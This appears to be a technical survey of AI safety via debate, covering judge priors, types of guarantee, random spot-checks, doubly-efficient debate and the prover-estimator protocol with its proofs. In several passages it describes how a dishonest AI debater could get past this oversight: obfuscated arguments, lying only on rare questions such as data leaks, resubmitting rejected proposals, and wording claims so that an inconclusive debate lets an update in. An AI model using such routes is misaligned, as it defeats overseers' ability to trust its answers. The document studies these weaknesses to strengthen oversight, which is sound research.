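Carro and colleagues got less consistent results with AI judges. Among judges given no particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Among judges instructed to hold a false general belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%.

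It is unclear how much these last results reveal about belief, because the judges were told both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that stuck to its false belief may just have given more weight to the first instruction. In the 2025 study, AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate after debate than the human judges (78.5% compared with 70.1%).

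Adding more judges doesn't necessarily correct a false prior belief, because a vote tends to preserve a belief that most of the panel shares. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of three people, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But panels of copies of one AI model showed no significant gain, and expanding them from three judges to seven didn't help.

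If developers discover that a prior is stale and tell the AI judge the new failure rate, the judge may not use it well. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most AI judges kept the same verdict in a large majority of cases when given extra context. They changed their verdicts mainly on subjects they probably knew less about, judging by how often the relevant words appeared in a large training dataset.

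AI judges can also defer too much. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) let judges inspect the work they were assessing, yet a single plain statement of an earlier verdict overturned many of their correct verdicts, with every judge model and on all five datasets. The proprietary models changed their verdicts more often when they investigated more, because they used the investigation to justify the earlier verdict. The paper recommends that judges rely on a stated prior only when their own investigation confirms it. That seems right for an opinion about a particular case, but it would be a mistake for an accurate failure rate, because investigation confirms nothing in an obfuscated debate and the failure rate may be the best information the judge has.

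Correcting the judge's prior outside the model may be safer. Suppose a judge was well calibrated when 5% of proposals were bad, so its prior odds that a proposal was good were 19 to 1. If 30% are now bad, the prior odds should be 7 to 3. When the judge reports 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, the debate has multiplied its prior odds by about 5.2. Applying the same factor to the new odds gives about 12 to 1, or 92%. When the judge reports 95%, the debate has left its odds unchanged, so the corrected figure is 70%. This method corrects the prior but assumes that the judge still interprets arguments correctly, which may no longer be true if the debaters have learned to obfuscate.

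### When rejection is the safe default

Many people instinctively reject any proposal that hasn't been shown to be good. That is sensible when doing nothing does little harm. For example, if an AI system offers a company a faster version of a program that already works, the company can keep the old version and miss out only on the extra speed.

A rejection has to be final. Suppose an obfuscated argument for a bad proposal looks conclusive to the judge one time in ten, and the system can resubmit the proposal with a new argument after each rejection. If the attempts are independent, the proposal has a 65% chance of being accepted within ten attempts.

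Rejection is a bad default when doing nothing is harmful. Suppose attackers are exploiting a security hole in a company's software, and the judge thinks a proposed patch has a 60% chance of working. Leaving the hole open does 100 units of damage. A faulty patch leaves it open and does another 20 units of damage. The expected damage from installing the patch is 48 units (40% of 120), compared with 100 from rejecting it. At these values, the company should install any patch with more than about a 17% chance of working.

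Whether a rule is cautious or reckless can also depend on how the question is worded. Suppose the judge treats every unproved claim as false. An unclear debate then keeps an update out if the claim is "this update is safe", but lets it in if the claim is "this update contains a back door". A dishonest system that wants the update installed would prefer the second wording, because it then only has to stop the judge from reaching a conclusion.

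Barnes and Christiano had their judges decide which of two answers was better, rather than whether a claim was true, because "true" can be ambiguous. This format also means that neither answer wins just because its opposite is unproved. But it doesn't settle what to do when the judge finds the answers equally good. Supervisors should therefore choose a default action before the debate, such as "if there is no verdict, we won't adopt the update", and follow it however the question is worded.

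The default can be a limited trial instead of full acceptance or full rejection. The company with the security hole could install the patch on a few machines where engineers can easily remove it. If the patch stops the attacks there, the company gains evidence that the debate couldn't provide. Such a trial is much less useful for a plan whose harm would appear only after everyone had adopted it.

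## Worst-case, high-probability and average-case guarantees

How much supervisors have to rely on priors and defaults depends on how often debate fails, and on which questions. Theorems about debate differ in the failures they allow. A protocol that is 99% reliable may be slightly unreliable on every question, or completely unreliable on one in a hundred.

Suppose one protocol relies on random checks, which have a 1% chance of missing a lie on every question. Another protocol is always wrong about whether a program leaks data and always right about everything else. Questions about data leaks make up 1% of all questions. On 10,000 typical questions, each protocol makes about 100 mistakes.

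Running the random-check protocol three times and taking the majority verdict cuts its error rate to about 0.03%. Repetition doesn't improve the blind-spot protocol, because it makes the same mistake each time. A security company that asks only about data leaks will always get a wrong answer, even though the guarantee of 99% average accuracy still holds.

An average-case guarantee offers some protection if the mix of questions changes only a little. If no question comes up more than *m* times as often as before, the error rate can grow at most *m*-fold, so a 1% error rate becomes at most 10% when *m* is 10. The security company asks about leaks 100 times as often as the typical user, so its bound is 100%.

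### What a dishonest debater may still do

Suppose Alice may defend false claims and Bob is honest. The main guarantees compare as follows:

| Guarantee | What it requires | What a dishonest Alice may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty on every question | Alice's false claim loses on every question, whatever her strategy | Exploit mistakes in the judge's own answers |
| High probability on every question | On every question and for every strategy, a false claim wins with probability at most *s* over the protocol's coin flips | Try repeatedly and hope for lucky coin flips |
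| Average over questions | For every strategy, false claims win on at most a share ε of questions drawn from a stated distribution | Win every time on a rare kind of question |
| Bounded computation | One of the guarantees above, but only against strategies within a computing limit | Win by using more computation, or a faster algorithm, than the theorem allows |
| Correct answers at equilibrium | Once neither debater can gain much by changing strategy, Alice's answers are right on all but a share ε of questions | Lie until training reaches the equilibrium, and on the remaining share ε afterwards |

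The 2018 theorem offers certainty on every question, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little of such a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob names one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks that gate. The paper's more general results also assume unlimited computing power, and it leaves open what happens when the debaters' computation is limited.

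A guarantee with high probability can be nearly as good as certainty. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes tests of proofs by AI agents in which a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million, whatever strategy the prover uses. This bound holds for each false claim separately, so no false claim can pass reliably. The guarantee requires that the prover cannot predict the verifier's coin flips, because a prover who knew which steps the verifier would check could put the error somewhere else.

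One system can also combine different guarantees. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes models trained to prove their own answers to a fixed verifier. Soundness holds against every prover, but the model's success rate in convincing the verifier is only an average over inputs. This seems sensible, because if the model does badly on some inputs, the verifier rejects some true answers but still doesn't accept false ones.

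Cryptographers distinguish interactive proofs, which are sound against every prover, from interactive arguments, which are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time (*Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, 2019). A debate guarantee is stronger if the honest side can win with limited computation, since real debaters have limits, but assuming that the liar is limited too weakens it, because a liar with more computation may win.

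Equilibrium guarantees describe what training should produce and give little assurance about any single verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress this limit for prover-estimator debate, whose guarantee is also an average over questions. They prove that the payoffs reward correct answers overall, not that the judge can tell who is right in every debate.

The kind of equilibrium also matters. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply to it. Prover-estimator debate has this form, so the honest reply that defeats a liar may depend on the liar's strategy. Honesty is a dominant strategy if it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues argue that training finds dominant strategies much more reliably, which is plausible because an honest debater doesn't have to relearn how to win each time the opponent changes.

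### How many random checks are enough

A judge can get a high-probability guarantee by checking an argument's steps at random, as long as a false conclusion requires a large fraction of its steps to be wrong. If at least 10% must be wrong, each check lands on a correct step with probability at most 0.9, and 44 checks all do so with probability at most 0.9⁴⁴, which is just under 1%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument.

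Random checking saves the judge almost no work if a single wrong step is enough to reach a false conclusion. In the earlier example of 1,024 steps with one error, the judge has to check 1,014 steps to bring the chance of missing the error below 1%. If a false conclusion needs at least ten wrong steps, 377 checks bring the chance of missing all of them below 1%.

These figures make precise the remark by Barnes and Christiano that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough or robust enough for a random search to find a flaw. An argument of 50 steps is small enough, because the judge can check every step. An argument of a million steps is robust enough if it takes 100,000 errors to make its conclusion false. The obfuscated arguments they described are neither, because they are long and one error is enough to make the conclusion false.

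Li and colleagues give an example of each kind of long argument. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she relies on. If Bob checks 17 of those she relies on at random, he will catch her more than 99% of the time. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one misrepresented paper could reverse the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50.

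For problems with exact mathematical definitions, the PCP theorem from complexity theory shows how to rewrite any proof so that reading just three randomly chosen bits gives a real chance of exposing a false one. The theorem no longer holds when the steps depend on a "black box" that people can question but can't write out as a program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their work on doubly-efficient debate that human judgement is this kind of black box, so they rely on competition between two debaters instead.

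### Random choices in a recursive debate

A recursive debate with *d* levels, in which each claim splits into *q* subclaims, has *q*ᵈ possible endpoints. If exactly one endpoint is false and Bob doesn't know which, choosing at random takes him to it with probability 1/*q*ᵈ. That is 1 in 1,024 for two subclaims and ten levels, as in the earlier example, and 1 in 390,625 for five subclaims and eight levels.

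A dishonest Alice therefore wins 99.9% of the smaller debates, far more than the half that the definition of soundness allows. She would also win a majority vote over many debates. The judge could instead reject the claim if any debate exposed a false endpoint, since an honest Alice has none. But if each debate chose its path independently, it would take about 4,700 debates to catch her with 99% probability. Checking 1,014 different endpoints directly would achieve the same probability with less work.

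Training would be slow for the same reason. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that developers would have to run about *q*ᵈ debates to see one in which Bob catches the flaw. In the other debates, Alice earns the same reward for lying as she would have for telling the truth.

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues improves on this by requiring robust arguments. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. She loses if Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to a few errors. Otherwise, he randomly chooses a subclaim for the next round, using probabilities calculated from how the subclaims combine. If Alice is lying, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ measures how sensitive each split is allowed to be. In the example with two thirds of the papers, ρ is 4.

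Suppose every claim in a debate rests on 99 papers in this way and there are five levels. The full tree has 99⁵ endpoints, or about 9.5 billion, but Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. The protocol still needs thousands of runs to make catching a lie likely, but the number of runs depends on how fragile the argument is, not on how many subclaims it has.

Within its class of problems, this protocol's guarantee holds with high probability on every question, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides. A few months earlier, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had written that they believed their own protocol, which covers the same class, needed an average-case analysis. But the new protocol doesn't help with true claims for which the debaters have only fragile arguments. Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs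 on the order of ρᵈ queries to find a flaw, so a protocol that uses far fewer would have to assume more about human judgement.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, but the argument doesn't have to be robust. Bob then points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

A reader of the 2020 post on obfuscated arguments had suggested a similar debate, in which both debaters would first write out detailed arguments that the judge could understand, then quote from each other's text. The reply in the comments was that debate would probably run much like this in practice, despite the limit on argument length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of debate that specifies exactly what resources it requires.

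Suppose a procedure answers a yes-or-no question in *T* steps, some of which ask for a human judgement. In the simplest version, the same human question always gets the same answer. The theorem then guarantees that:

- the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power;
- the honest debater needs only on the order of *T* log *T* steps of computation;
- the number of human judgements needed to settle the debate stays constant, however large *T* is.

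"Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge do limited work. If the procedure has a million steps, the honest debater does perhaps 20 million steps, up to a constant factor, and the judge makes at most one human judgement. In the paper's example of an AI system drafting a contract, a person would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

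The proof is simple. If Alice is honest, every step is correct and Bob has no error to point out. If she claims a false result, at least one step must be wrong given the steps before it. Bob finds such a step by carrying out the procedure himself and comparing his results with hers. Extra computing power doesn't help Alice, because she still has to write down a false step that Bob can recognise.

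Obfuscation fails because Alice can't rely on a subclaim that neither side can settle. In the factoring example, she would have to write out the support for her claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X. A list of every possible factor she tried would be far too long for any computer to produce. The honest proof that the number is composite is a quick test, which she can write out in full.

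The protocol also works when Alice has to find a solution herself, such as a plan with a justification for each part. Bob then looks for a wrong step in the check of her solution. The theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has a valid solution, and it bounds only the work she needs to do to defend it, so she loses if she can't find a solution, even when one exists.

### Human judgements that vary

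People often disagree about whether a step is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by treating each judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person, so a question gets a "yes" with some probability.

Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. When Alice leaves out a study, she must state the probability that a person would say it has a clear methodological flaw, for example 75%. The debaters then draw a yes or no answer with that probability and continue from it. To keep the draw fair, each names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, which gives a random result as long as one of them chose at random. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

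In this version, honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when her claim is true, and dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 when it is false. The probabilities are over the coin flips and the people sampled, and the bounds hold for every question the theorem covers. A majority vote over about 130 repetitions would raise the honest side's chance of winning to 99%.

The theorem needs a further condition because small errors in many probabilities can add up. The procedure has to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that if each judgement's probability changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements and the debaters' work both grow with *K*².

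Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast taking an average with asking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose 100 people answer a question and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The share of "yes" answers will hardly change, but there is a 43% chance that an odd number of answers will be wrong, which would change whether the "yes" count is odd. Robustness is therefore required again once judgements vary, even though Alice has written out every step.

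A constant number of judgements can also be very large. With *K* = 1, the paper's protocol has the judge sample about 20 million answers when Bob objects, because the judge has to detect errors of a fraction of a percentage point. Theorists don't usually try to minimise the constants in such proofs, and the version of this proof that the researchers checked by computer uses different ones. The theorem shows that the number of judgements need not grow with the length of the argument, but it doesn't show that a real debate would need few of them.

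### What remained unsolved in 2024

The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that someone has to produce the full argument. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' code-review example, the code's author would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance, instead of explaining only the pieces that the critic challenged.

The full argument for an AI system's answer may also be impractically long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. The model might solve a problem in a few steps that people can't judge, while an argument they could judge might be about as long as the training data. The theorem still applies to such a problem, but the debate would be too long for anyone to run.

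Recursion would save a lot of work here if it were sound. Suppose the model's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and justifying each step to a person takes another 1,000. The full argument has a million steps, but a debate that expands only the step Bob challenges needs about 2,000. With five such levels, the full argument has 10¹⁵ steps and the debate needs about 5,000. However, Bob has to know which step to challenge, so obfuscated arguments become possible again.

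The post explored one possible remedy, in which Bob tests whether Alice can solve the kind of subproblem she relies on. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a given range. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she pretends to know it too. This works only if she can't tell his problem from a real one, and if he can create a problem together with its solution. For some puzzles that use cryptographic hash functions, creating such a pair is too hard. The researchers didn't know for which problems the idea would work.

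They also left open what happens when human judges are wrong. All of these theorems define the correct answer as whatever the procedure would give if people judged every step. If people consistently misjudge some kind of step, a dishonest debater can exploit that error without breaking any rule of the protocol. The theorem with varying judgements covers disagreement between people, but not a mistake that most of them share. The researchers' 2024 conference slides list such biases, along with obfuscated arguments, as future work.

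The theorem also doesn't fully cover the way the researchers expect people to use the protocol. Human judges would settle debates only during training. Afterwards, debates would run without them, and users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob pointed out a flaw. The theorem proves that Bob can find any flaw with a feasible amount of computation, but not that training will teach him how. If he hasn't learned, a false answer from Alice will go unchallenged even though the full argument is available to check.

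## Prover-estimator debate and its guarantee against false claims

Doubly-efficient debate prevents obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument, which may be too long for anyone to produce. Prover-estimator debate goes back to recursion, so the debaters expand only one branch of the argument. Bob, the second debater, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, whereas earlier recursive protocols required him to find the false one. If nobody can find the error in Alice's argument, then she can't find it either, and Bob can keep her from gaining from the error just by being honest about his uncertainty.

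Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in 2025 with a theorem stating that it rewards correct answers. The theorem contained an error, which they repaired in July 2026 by defining stable arguments in terms of marginal probabilities. The repaired theorem limits a dishonest debater's average reward whether or not its arguments are stable, but it guarantees an honest debater a reward only if its arguments are stable.

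### How a debate runs

The first debater, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. The second, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four steps:

1. The prover splits the current claim into *q* subclaims. A rule fixed in advance, such as a majority vote, determines how the answers to the subclaims combine into an answer to the claim.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. From these, anyone can work out the probability that a particular subclaim is true, which is its marginal probability.
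3. A trusted random draw picks one combination, and the rule turns it into a yes or no for the current claim. On average, this tests whether the new probabilities agree with the one the estimator gave the claim earlier.
4. The prover picks a subclaim to debate next and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.

After *d* rounds, the debate reaches a leaf, a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. A copy of the prover that has not seen the debate writes out the part of the argument the leaf refers to, so the prover can't adapt that part to what the estimator has said.

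The prover is rewarded for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose the estimator gives a subclaim a 70% chance of being true and the prover calls this too low. If the next round's draw makes the subclaim true, the prover gains 0.3 times the stake for that round. If the draw makes it false, the prover loses 0.7 times the stake. The prover therefore gains on average only if the estimator's new probabilities imply a chance above 70%. If the prover calls an estimate too high, the signs are reversed, and if it calls the estimate about right, it gains and loses nothing. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

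The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, they are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and then 1 when the judge checks the leaf. The prover also gets an initial reward of 1/256 if its answer matches a yes or no that the protocol draws using the estimator's first probability.

### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In the 2018 protocol, Bob would have to guess which one to challenge.

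The estimator can instead treat the claim as certainly false and exactly one of the ten subclaims as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true. Every combination the protocol might draw contains one false subclaim, so the new probabilities are fully consistent with the estimator's verdict on the claim.

The prover now has to choose a subclaim and say whether the estimate is too low or too high. If it says "too low", it will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 times the stake, but one time in ten it will be wrong and lose 0.9 times the stake. On average it gains nothing, and the same is true if it says "too high". To do better, the prover would have to know something about which subclaim is false.

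Splitting again doesn't help the prover. If it divides the chosen subclaim into another ten, the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true, and after a third round, 99.9%. The full argument then has 1,000 leaves, only one of them false. The judge will almost always find that the leaf it checks is true, but the estimator has already given that outcome a 99.9% chance, so the prover averages zero.

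The estimator does have to track how the subclaims depend on each other. If it had treated the ten subclaims as independent, each 90% likely, it would have implied a 35% chance that all ten were true, contradicting its verdict that the claim is certainly false. A prover who had called that verdict too low would then gain 35% of 1/64, or about 0.005, which is more than the initial reward.

### Estimates that the prover cannot tell from the truth

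In the example, the estimator is safe because it has as much information as the prover about which subclaim is false. The proof extends this to arguments in general using a concept from the theory of prediction, introduced in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). A predictor assigns each case a probability. A test takes the case, the prediction and an outcome, and outputs "yes" or "no". The outcome is either what really happened or one simulated by a random draw with the predicted probability. The predictor is indistinguishable from the truth, up to a margin ε, if for every test in a given class, the rates of "yes" on real and simulated outcomes differ by at most ε.

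Suppose it rains on 30% of days, including every Monday, and a forecaster always predicts a 30% chance of rain. A test that ignores the day of the week won't detect the error. But a test that outputs "yes" whenever it rains on a Monday will do so on 14% of days with real weather and only 4% of days with weather simulated from the forecasts. To pass that test, the forecaster must learn that it always rains on Mondays, but doesn't need to know whether it will rain on any particular Tuesday.

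According to *Outcome Indistinguishability*, if the tests include every efficient computation, even the most sceptical scientist cannot refute the predictor through observation alone. Prover-estimator debate needs a much weaker guarantee, in which the outcomes are the true answers to the subclaims and the tests are small computations that can consult the prover a few times. The prover's decisions about which subclaim to pursue, and whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, are tests of this kind. If those decisions gave the prover a large average reward, they would distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the true answers.

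The comparison is an average over questions because on any single question, each subclaim is either true or false. An estimate of 90% can't exactly match the truth of one subclaim, but it can be accurate for a large collection of subclaims if 90% of them are true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator of limited size can always pass these tests. Their construction starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If some test can tell the estimator's draws from the true answers by more than a small margin δ, the construction adjusts the probabilities to reduce that test's advantage, then checks for another such test. This is a form of gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. A standard result limits the number of adjustments, and therefore the size of the finished estimator.

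### Limits on what any prover can earn

The main theorem, Theorem 6.1, has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If an honest prover has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, then its expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does and however much computing power the estimator has.
- **Soundness.** For every prover, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most P(correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here P(correct) is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that can be as small as one likes, at the price of a larger estimator.

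With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. If η is 0.00008, a prover who answers 30% of questions wrongly averages at most about 0.0028, and one who is always wrong averages at most 0.00008. The reward gap between always being right and always being wrong is close to 0.0039. This gap depends on ρ, whereas the gap from choosing branches at random would shrink as 1/*q*ᵈ.

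The proof of soundness starts with the initial reward, which the prover gets when its answer matches a draw from the estimator's first probability. Since the prover can't distinguish such draws from the truth, its answers match them about as often as they match the truth. A prover that is right on 70% of questions therefore averages about 70% of the initial reward.

The later rounds should add almost nothing to the prover's average reward. Replacing the random draw in one round with the true answers to the subclaims changes that reward by less than δ, because otherwise the prover's behaviour would distinguish the draw from the true answers. With the true answers, the rule returns the true answer to the current claim, so the round compares that answer with the probability the estimator gave the claim one round earlier. To gain from this, the prover would need to know whether that probability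 was too high or too low. That knowledge would distinguish the earlier estimates from the truth, so it can't add more than δ either.

Each round therefore adds less than 2δ. At the leaf, the judge's ruling replaces the draw, and the same reasoning applies. The total stays below η if δ is small enough for the number of rounds.

The guarantee against false claims does not require the prover's argument to be stable, or even the prover to know the answers to its own subclaims. This matters because a dishonest prover can split a claim however it likes. Brown-Cohen and Irving write that stability is needed "for usefulness, but not for safety".

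### Stability and the honest prover's reward

An honest prover faces a different problem, because the estimator might lie. Suppose the prover defends a true claim and the estimator assigns it a probability of zero. To stay consistent, the estimator must give the subclaims probabilities that also imply the claim is false. If it can do this with only a tiny error on each subclaim, the prover will have no large error to point out.

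Stability limits how likely the estimator is to get a claim wrong through small errors on its subclaims. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, an estimator whose marginal probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth gives the wrong answer to the claim with probability at most ρε. A majority vote in which two thirds of the papers support the conclusion has ρ of about 4. A split into ten subclaims that must all be true has ρ = 10.

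Li and colleagues relate ρ to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory defined by an optimisation problem with two forms. One form measures how thinly an estimator can spread an error that reverses the conclusion, and the other measures how heavily a checker would have to sample the subclaims to be sure of covering any such error. The two forms always give the same value, so if such an error can't be spread very thinly, the argument is also easy to check by sampling.

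The 2025 definition of stability used conditional probabilities instead of marginal ones. It considered only estimators whose error on each subclaim was small however the earlier subclaims had turned out, which left out estimators that concentrate their errors in a few combinations. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim, so reversing the majority would require 17 of the 66 to be wrong. If the estimator gives each of the 66 an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the majority has less than one chance in a trillion of reversing. Suppose instead that it gives a 92% chance that all 66 are right and an 8% chance that a random 17 are wrong. Each paper still has only about a 2% chance of being wrong, but the majority now has an 8% chance of reversing. The corrected definition covers both estimators, because it limits only the marginal probabilities and allows any pattern of dependence.

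With a stable argument, the estimator loses more by lying than by agreeing with the prover. Take ρ = 4 and three rounds again, and suppose the estimator gives a true claim a 0% chance. If it then tells the truth about the subclaims in the first round, it is 100 points out at a stake of 1/64. If it stays consistent in that round by being 25 points out on the subclaims, and tells the truth a round later, the stake is 1/16. Waiting another round reduces the error to 6.25 points but raises the stake to 1/4. If it lies all the way to the leaf, it is about 1.6 points out at a stake of 1. The penalty is 1/64 in each case, compared with 1/256 for agreeing with the prover at the start.

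The full proof adds up all the rewards. The honest prover always calls the direction of the error correctly and pursues the subclaim on which the estimator is most wrong. Let *e*₀ be the estimator's error on the original claim, and *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ its errors on the subclaims that the prover selects. The prover's expected rewards are then at least:

| Stage | Expected reward to the honest prover |
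|---|---|
| Initial reward | (1 − *e*₀)/256 |
| Round 1 | (*e*₀ − 4*e*₁)/64 |
| Round 2 | (*e*₁ − 4*e*₂)/16 |
| Round 3 | (*e*₂ − 4*e*₃)/4 |
| Leaf | *e*₃ |

Stability limits what the estimator recovers in each round to at most four times its error on the next subclaim. The prover's loss from this cancels against the prover's gain one stage later, so the total is 1/256 + 3*e*₀/256, with no *e*₁, *e*₂ or *e*₃ terms. Any error on the original claim increases the prover's payoff, so the estimator does best to be honest, and the prover gets at least 1/256. The same cancellation works for any ρ and any number of rounds. The sum printed in the corrected proof has a wrong sign and a wrong index, but the bound holds once the estimator's loss at the leaf equals its error on the last selected subclaim.

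The cancellation fails for a fragile argument. Suppose a claim is true because exactly 50 of 99 papers support it. The estimator can say the claim is false because one of the 50 papers is wrong, with each equally likely. Its estimate for each of those papers is then off by only 2 percentage points. If the rest of the argument is stable, the estimator loses 0.02 × 1/16, or about 0.001, by lying, instead of the 0.0039 it would lose by agreeing. A capable estimator will therefore lie, so the honest prover will earn less than it was supposed to.

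An estimator facing a false claim with one bad paper hidden among the 50 would honestly give the same probabilities, so the rewards can't penalise it in one case but not the other. The protocol therefore doesn't reliably give fragile arguments the honest reward, whether their conclusions are true or false.

### What training should lead to

Theorem 6.2 combines the two bounds to predict how a trained prover would behave. It assumes that the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator replies as well as it can, and the prover can no longer gain much by switching strategies. It also assumes that stable, answerable arguments exist for nearly all questions. Under these assumptions, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

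If the prover were wrong more often than that, soundness would keep its payoff below what an honest strategy could earn, so it could increase its payoff by switching. The 5ε is the sum of the permitted failures: 2ε for questions without stable, answerable arguments, ε for the margin η, and 2ε for training that stops slightly short of the equilibrium.

With ε = 0.02, the prover is right on more than 90% of questions. In exchange, the theorem requires stability and answerability each to fail on no more than ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is about 0.008%:

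| Rounds (ρ = 4, ε = 0.02) | Honest prover's guaranteed payoff | Each condition may fail on at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 1 question in 800 |
| 3 | 1/256 | 1 in 12,800 |
| 5 | 1/4,096 | 1 in 204,800 |
| 10 | about 1 in 4.2 million | 1 in about 210 million |

The requirement is so strict because the leaf has a stake of 1, while the honest payoff is only 1/256. An honest prover that loses one debate at the leaf can lose as much as it earned in 256 others. It could avoid such losses by saying the estimates are about right whenever it knew its argument was weak, but the theorem does not assume it knows when that is the case.

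Training also has to stop very near the equilibrium. The prover's average payoff must be within 0.00008 of the best possible, although the payoff from a single debate can be thousands of times larger than that margin. The theorem shows what behavior the incentives favor, but much less about whether ordinary training could follow such a weak signal.

A prover can also be dishonest on a rare subject and lose almost nothing. If 0.5% of questions are about data leaks and the prover lies on all of them, soundness guarantees a loss of only 0.5% of 0.0039, or about 0.00002. That is smaller than the margins the theorem allows, so a prover could reach the equilibrium without learning to be honest about data leaks.

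### What the estimator has to know

The soundness bound holds only for an estimator built for a particular prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update.

The estimator also needs access to what the prover knows. In the theorem, it can consult the prover as often as its size allows. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the guarantee needs an assumption like "B knows what A knows", where A is the prover and B is the estimator. He thought this should hold if the debaters are similar models and the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or context. The assumption fails if the prover is a much stronger or very different model.

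In the example with ten subclaims, a dishonest prover can earn at least as much as an honest one. Suppose the prover knows which subclaim is false, picks one of the nine true ones and says the estimate of 90% is too low. If it then defends that subclaim with a stable argument, it earns at least 0.1 × 1/16, or about 0.006. The estimator could lose less by accepting the false claim at the start, but the prover would then earn 0.0039, the same as an honest prover.

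Even with shared knowledge, the estimator may need an enormous amount of computation. Its size in the proof is proportional to *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims, because it has to handle every combination of answers. For ten subclaims, the exponential factor is 2³⁰, or about a billion. With the earlier figures of three rounds and a margin of 0.00008, the bound is then roughly 10¹⁹ operations for each bit of the question, ignoring a constant factor. For the 99 papers, the exponential factor alone is about 10⁸⁹.

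These are upper limits, and a much smaller estimator may often work. In the example with ten subclaims, one sentence was enough to describe the estimator's probabilities. Having more pieces of evidence makes a conclusion less likely to depend on any one of them, but the upper limit on the estimator rises exponentially with their number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by treating *q* as a constant that doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

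The proof also does not provide a way to build the estimator. Each adjustment in the construction compares the estimator's probabilities with the true answers to the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm cannot be run, because getting those answers would take exponential computation. The proof uses it only to show that a small enough estimator exists. Training would have to find that estimator from the rewards alone. In the comments, Jacob Pfau asked whether this was why the result had not done more to persuade Barnes, who doubts that the protocol resolves her original examples.

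Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, raised the problem of biased judges. Suppose people tend to think claims are improbable when they sound negative. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so it could word them to make the judge's beliefs contradict each other. The estimator would then lose whether it agreed with the judge or stayed consistent. Irving called this a big issue. He explained that debate is a faster way to evaluate a large argument, so if people would misjudge the argument even after checking every branch, debate can't be expected to do better. He thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error.

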